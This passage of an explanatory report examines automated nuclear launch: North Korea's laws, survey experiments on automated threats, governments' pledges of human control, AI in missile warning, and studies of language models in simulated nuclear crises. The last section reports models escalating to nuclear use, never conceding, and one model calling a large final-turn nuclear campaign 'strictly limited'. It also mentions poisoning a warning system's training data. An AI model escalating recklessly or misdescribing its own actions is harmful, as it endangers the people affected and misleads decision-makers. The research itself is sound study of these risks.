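On this reading, which is the most plausible, "automatic" describes what the law expects people to do. But North Korea has not published the operation plan, and outsiders cannot rule out that some of the equipment is automatic. The arrangement suits Kim politically because he does not have to name a successor or trust his generals' judgement. However, he would have to issue the order in time. If he doubted that the arrangement would work after an attack, he might be tempted to use his weapons early.

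Human involvement would not make the arrangement safe, because an officer who lost contact with the capital, like Eisenhower's commanders, might not know why. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* raised a similar concern about Kim giving launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis.

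### The constitutional change of 2026

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if a foreign attack killed Kim. Fox News credited the story to the *Telegraph*. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) attributed the details to a briefing by South Korean intelligence. The story was plausible because an Israeli strike had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and North Korea's parliament had amended the constitution in March.

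The reports seem to have merged two documents. ARY News located the automatic strike in Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, and the wording it gave is very close to the 2022 text. The constitutional provision is Article 89, which the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) quotes alongside the earlier text. The new article puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and states that he "may also delegate authority" to use them to the nuclear command organisation. As quoted there, it neither requires him to delegate nor mentions an automatic strike. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* distinguishes the two texts in its body, though not in its title.

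North Korea put its full constitution online in November 2026. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) says the text confirmed earlier reports of changes to the country's territory and greater authority for Kim. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) also lists stronger control over the nuclear forces among the main changes, but it does not list an automatic strike.

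Analysts disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that Article 89 only made existing plans public, because the 2022 law already provided for others to take over. But an earlier 38 North article found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The earlier reading fits the quoted clauses better, since under them the command organisation assists Kim rather than replacing him. Article 89 therefore seems to have added an explicit legal basis for other people to order a launch, even if secret plans already allowed it. It also makes a fully automatic system look less likely, because a system that launched by itself would not require Kim to delegate anything.

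### Automation as a way to tie a leader's hands

A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because the country that carried it out would probably be destroyed in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

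Schwartz and Horowitz apply this idea to automated launch. Leaders have other ways to make a threat more believable, such as announcing it publicly, putting missiles on high alert or giving officers launch authority. But each leaves the final decision to a person, who may refuse at the last moment. A computer does not take into account how much harm the war would do unless its programmers have designed it to. A leader who switches on an automatic system gives up part of the choice and so "ties his hands".

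Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz worry more that an aggressor might use automation to keep what it has seized.

### The experiments on the British public and MPs

Three survey experiments tested the theory, with hypotheses registered beforehand so that they could not be adjusted to fit the results. The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

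All participants first read a version of the scenario in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one or both of two versions in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In one, Putin would make the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected the missiles or aircraft. In that version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the AI system was on.

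After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the risk that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Sample | Believed chance of a strike | Support for crossing the line | Believed risk of a mistaken strike |
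| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The second survey was a harder test because it left out the first survey's statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement because a real system might include an override. They also used the milder wording for the MPs, and showed each MP both nuclear threats in random order to get more data from a small sample.

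Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 percent of participants thought a strike was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

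The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that automated threats were more credible and made people readier to back down. But the MPs thought a strike about equally likely whether the threat was automated or controlled by Putin, and they were still less willing to cross the line when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

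Participants also knew for certain that the system was on. In a real crisis they would have to rely on Moscow's statements and on intelligence reports, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the resulting doubt could weaken the threat. The evidence comes from one country and one scenario, and survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. It supports the claim that automation might help a coercer somewhat, but not a precise estimate of how much.

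### What the threat costs the country that makes it

Let p be the chance of a strike that the target expects if it crosses the line, L its loss from that strike, and S the stake, meaning the value it places on what it would give up by yielding. A target that weighs only these things yields when

pL > S.

By the formula, using the MPs' average estimates, an MP should yield to Putin's own threat if Estonia was worth less to them than 38.5 percent of the loss from a strike. Automating the threat raises this threshold to 39.1 percent. Very few MPs should have valued Estonia between those two thresholds, so the formula does not explain a drop of nine percentage points in support, which is a reason to take the other two explanations seriously.

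The formula also assumes that yielding removes the danger. If the system might fire by mistake anyway, with a chance a, crossing the line adds only p − a to the risk, and the target should yield when

(p − a)L > S.

In the first public survey, automation raised p by about 12 points and a by about 13, so the extra risk from crossing the line hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. This works only if backing down gets the system switched off, because otherwise the target faces much of the risk whatever it does.

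The threatening country has to count its own losses too. Suppose it gains G if the target yields and loses D in a nuclear war. Automation raises the chance that the target yields from q₀ to q₁, and f is the chance that the system fires although the target has not crossed the line. If the leader would never have carried out the threat personally, automating it is worthwhile only when

(q₁ − q₀)G > fD + (1 − q₁)D.

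The first term on the right is the expected loss from a false trigger, and the second is the expected loss if the target defies the threat and the system fires. If G is 1, D is 50, and automation raises the chance that the target yields from 60 to 69 percent, the expected gain is 0.09. A chance of a false trigger above 0.18 percent would be enough to outweigh that gain. The expected loss from defiance is 15.5, more than 170 times the gain.

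These numbers are invented, but they show that an automated threat is a very bad bet unless the target is almost certain to give in. A leader would do better to announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it. The target can work this out too, and it is much harder to see whether software has an override than whether a car has a steering wheel.

A dead hand that only retaliates is meant to fire only after an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Such an attack is already unlikely, so the risk of a false trigger matters more. That risk also builds up over time, and a system with a 0.1 percent chance of firing by mistake each year would have about a 4 percent chance over 40 years. The United States would gain little from such a system, because its submarines already make retaliation very likely. North Korea might gain more, since an enemy could reasonably hope to stop retaliation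 by killing the country's leader. But a mistaken launch would probably lead to the destruction of the government that the law is meant to protect.

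## Pledges, laws and AI tests on human control of nuclear launch

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

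These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but most are much vaguer about machines that detect an attack, judge whether it is real or advise a leader on how to respond.

### What the promises cover

| Date | Who | Wording | Does it cover warning and advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" | Not mentioned |
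| Summer 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes, if "critical" |
| November 2024 | China, United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
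| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | No |
| December 2026 | Members of the nuclear ban treaty | Call on nuclear states to ensure human control | Yes, early warning is named |

The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest promise of any nuclear states. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the promise that October in its review of nuclear policy. "Informing" seems to cover everything from the first warning onwards, including satellite reports, threat assessments and lists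 of options for the president. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and the three governments have not said publicly which ones those are. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who read a computer's conclusion aloud to the president would meet it.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on a narrower statement that covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead to it. It was still the first time the two countries had made such a statement jointly. The broader wording had already proved hard to get other countries to adopt. The United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but left it out of the version that other countries endorsed that November.

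The American defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, put a form of the pledge into law. Under the act, the use of AI should not compromise how nuclear weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These provisions cover only the weapons and what happens after the president has decided, so using AI to tell the president that an attack is under way would not breach them.

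The provision is also a statement of policy, with no penalty or ban on spending attached. A bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2023 would have prohibited federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass it. The difference between a policy statement and a ban could matter in court. A statement of what AI "should not" do gives a judge little to enforce, and opponents of American nuclear weapons in the 1980s did better when they could point to a specific statutory duty.

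None of these commitments lets outsiders check whether a government is keeping it. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could count missiles and watch their destruction. Software is much harder to inspect, because a government can change it quickly and has good reason not to show an adversary how its warning system works. Even an inspector inside a command post could only see an officer approve an order, not tell how much judgement the officer had used. Exercises, contracts and testimony may provide some evidence, but most of what outsiders know about Perimeter came from retired officials years after the system went on duty.

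### The General Assembly vote

Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the same opponents in that vote, except for the Central African Republic.

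The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments would report on this voluntarily, and only as far as national security allowed.

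The word "including" makes the resolution's demand broader than a rule about AI alone. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, defines AI in this context as systems trained on large amounts of data rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a simple program that fired missiles whenever certain sensors tripped would not count as AI, but the demand would still cover it.

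The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France delivered the *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) for itself, Britain and the United States. According to RSIS, the three could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The resolution indeed mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan, which also abstained, said the text did not account for both risks outside command systems and differences between nuclear states in how they manage their forces and what they disclose.

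However, Switzerland complained about benefits in much the same way and still voted yes. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Both statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The omission of benefits might therefore explain an abstention better than a vote against, especially as the three Western powers had already promised human involvement in "informing" a decision. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states that voted no did not want to create expectations about their conduct. They may also have disliked the request to publish their doctrines, since they rarely disclose details of their command systems.

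Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text's ambition and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland pointed out that the resolution does not specify what human control of nuclear weapons requires. This is a serious gap, because a government could satisfy a loose definition by having an officer approve whatever the computer recommended.

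### Russia, India and the ban treaty

According to RSIS, Russia objected that the General Assembly should not discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. At the same session, Russia also voted against a resolution on military AI in general and another on autonomous weapons. Its record fits a general reluctance to let the UN deal with military AI, and does not show that it wants machines to launch its missiles. Jensen and colleagues count Russia among the seven states that affirm human control.

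The United States has taken a similar line. According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), it supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. In October 2026 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to debate military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, who include five of the nuclear states, also failed to reach consensus at their 2026 review conference, which ended in May, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

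India told the committee on 19 October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that it supported the principle of human decision, according to News India Times (2026). Jensen and colleagues had already counted India among the seven in August, so the statement confirmed an existing position. India's wording, like that from Lima, covers only the decision itself.

The nine nuclear states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty's 75 members warned that AI in command and "early warning systems" could raise nuclear risks, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Speakers at a forum connected with the conference had warned that AI would leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim (2026), in *Experts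 Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The members' declaration covers early warning, which several of the nuclear states' own pledges leave out, but the members have no nuclear weapons and their declaration does not bind the states that do.

### AI in nuclear command today

Governments publish little about AI in their nuclear systems, and most of what is public concerns the United States. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI and data analysis "improve our deterrence posture". His successor went further in March 2026, saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quoted both statements in a July speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

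Neither statement shows that AI helps to judge missile warnings. Strategic Command also does a great deal of planning and intelligence work, and "integral" could refer to that.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how existing American early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

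Agahi also describes researchers' proposals for software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. A fault detector might have helped with NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980.

No public evidence shows that any country lets an AI system order a nuclear launch. The 2022 pledges seem to permit the American projects as long as people remain involved.

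### How much a person controls in a few minutes

Critics object that a president who has minutes to act on a machine's assessment would formally make the decision but have very little control over it, because the machine would have determined what the president believed about the attack. Kimball warns that AI's speed may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. RSIS adds that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's, so operators under pressure may rely on them too much.

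Presidents already depend on machines, since computers have always had to process the satellite data. AI would therefore not take away a direct view of events that presidents once had. But it could change the middle of the process, where duty crews compare sensors, notice numbers that make no sense and consider what else is happening in the world. Officers stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 at that stage.

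An AI filter that removes most false alarms could leave the risk of a mistaken launch unchanged. With two serious false warnings a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, that risk is about 8 percent over 40 years. If AI cut the false warnings to one every two years, the risk would fall to about 2 percent, provided people judged the remaining warnings as well as before. If the chance of each one causing a launch rose to 1 in 250, the risk would return to about 8 percent, and at 1 in 100 it would be 18 percent.

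These numbers are invented, but the chance could plausibly rise. The warnings that passed a good filter would be the most convincing, and crews would have less practice at dismissing alarms and might show automation bias. No public trial has measured both these effects and the benefit of fewer false alarms, so it is unknown which would be greater.

AI might also give the president more time. On Bruce Blair's timetable, software that assessed a warning immediately would save the three minutes that crews take to do it, giving the president ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the radar evidence would not arrive any sooner, and the extra minutes would help only if commanders did not use them to launch earlier.

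### Ways to make control effective

Some proposals would give people other evidence to check the machine against. The American rule that two different kinds of sensor must detect an attack already does this, and Agahi suggests combining AI analysis with additional sensor and intelligence data. The benefit depends on keeping the sources separate, because an AI model that interprets both the satellite and the radar data can make the same mistake about both.

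If there are 2,000 false warnings for every real attack, and an independent second sensor wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of them, a confirmed warning has a one in three chance of being real. If shared software raised the rate of wrong confirmations to one in 20, the second sensor would confirm 100 false warnings for each real attack, and that chance would fall to about 1 percent. A sensible rule would give officers at least one channel that no AI model has filtered or merged with the others. This would also protect against missing a real attack. RSIS warns that an enemy who corrupted a system's training data could teach it to ignore a real threat.

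Another approach is to limit what AI may assess. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting missile launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a good example, because the difficulty was working out what it was for. A rule based on this distinction could let software report what the sensors had detected, with a confidence level, and leave people to judge what the launch meant.

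In practice the boundary would be hard to maintain. Software that ranks tracks by how dangerous they look is already making part of the judgement, and officers short of time may not check the raw data. Kimball also reports that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, make nuclear decisions. A state could prohibit this use more easily than it could regulate every program used in warning, because there are few such tools and they do a distinct job. None of the pledges in the table prohibits it.

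The remaining proposals aim to lengthen decision time, which would help whether or not a country used AI. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that warns of the danger of hair-trigger alerts and advocates taking weapons off alert. If the United States gave up launch on warning, as Frank von Hippel proposes, officers could investigate a computer's assessment instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

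This is probably the most effective answer to the objection, but also the hardest to adopt, because a military would have to give up an option it values. By contrast, governments can promise human control without changing their forces.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could influence a nuclear decision even with no role in warning or launch. Staff might use one to draft options or summarise intelligence for a president. Jensen and colleagues argue that LLMs may shape the analysis that informs nuclear decisions, though they do not endorse using LLMs to make the decisions themselves. Several research teams have tested how the models behave in imaginary crises.

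In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run eight invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Developers have long since replaced these models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed later experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender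 to all-out nuclear war.

Payne also had the simulation occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side was told that this was an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
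| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model appears to have had 14 chances to reach a threshold, counting both sides when it played itself, so one case changes a percentage by about seven points. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases an accident turned the model's less extreme choice into all-out war, although Payne describes them as the model's choice in some footnotes.

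No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved making a concession, even when it was losing. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won 75 percent of its games against the other models. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn while describing it as "strictly limited to military targets".

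The deadlines in Payne's games were turn limits, which fixed when the game would end and who would then have lost. They did not give the model less time to think, so the results are not direct evidence about short warning times. A player who is about to lose has little reason to protect its reputation on the final turn, so a human player might also gamble. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story.

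The games also had winners and no real casualties, so a model may have avoided concessions because it treated the exercise as a contest. The models played only against each other, so the results do not show how people would have behaved under the same rules. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that they "can be".

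In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler format: multiple-choice questions, which they put to eight American and Chinese models. They started with 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. Half the scenarios were about escalation, with answer choices ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

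The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 percent.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 26 percent of such games, still well below the 64 to 86 percent he found. The models were mostly different, but the format probably explains much of the remaining gap. Unlike a model answering a single question, a model in a long game has a position to defend and an opponent who keeps escalating.

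In otherwise identical scenarios, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a real difference in how North Korea would act, or just what the models had read about it. Three models also chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the advised country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Staff who described a crisis in dramatic terms might therefore receive more aggressive advice.

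When researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the answer options each time and used a setting that allows randomness. A less random setting would make the answers more consistent, but it would not make them better. An officer in a real crisis would probably ask only once, and would not know whether the model would have recommended something else a minute later.
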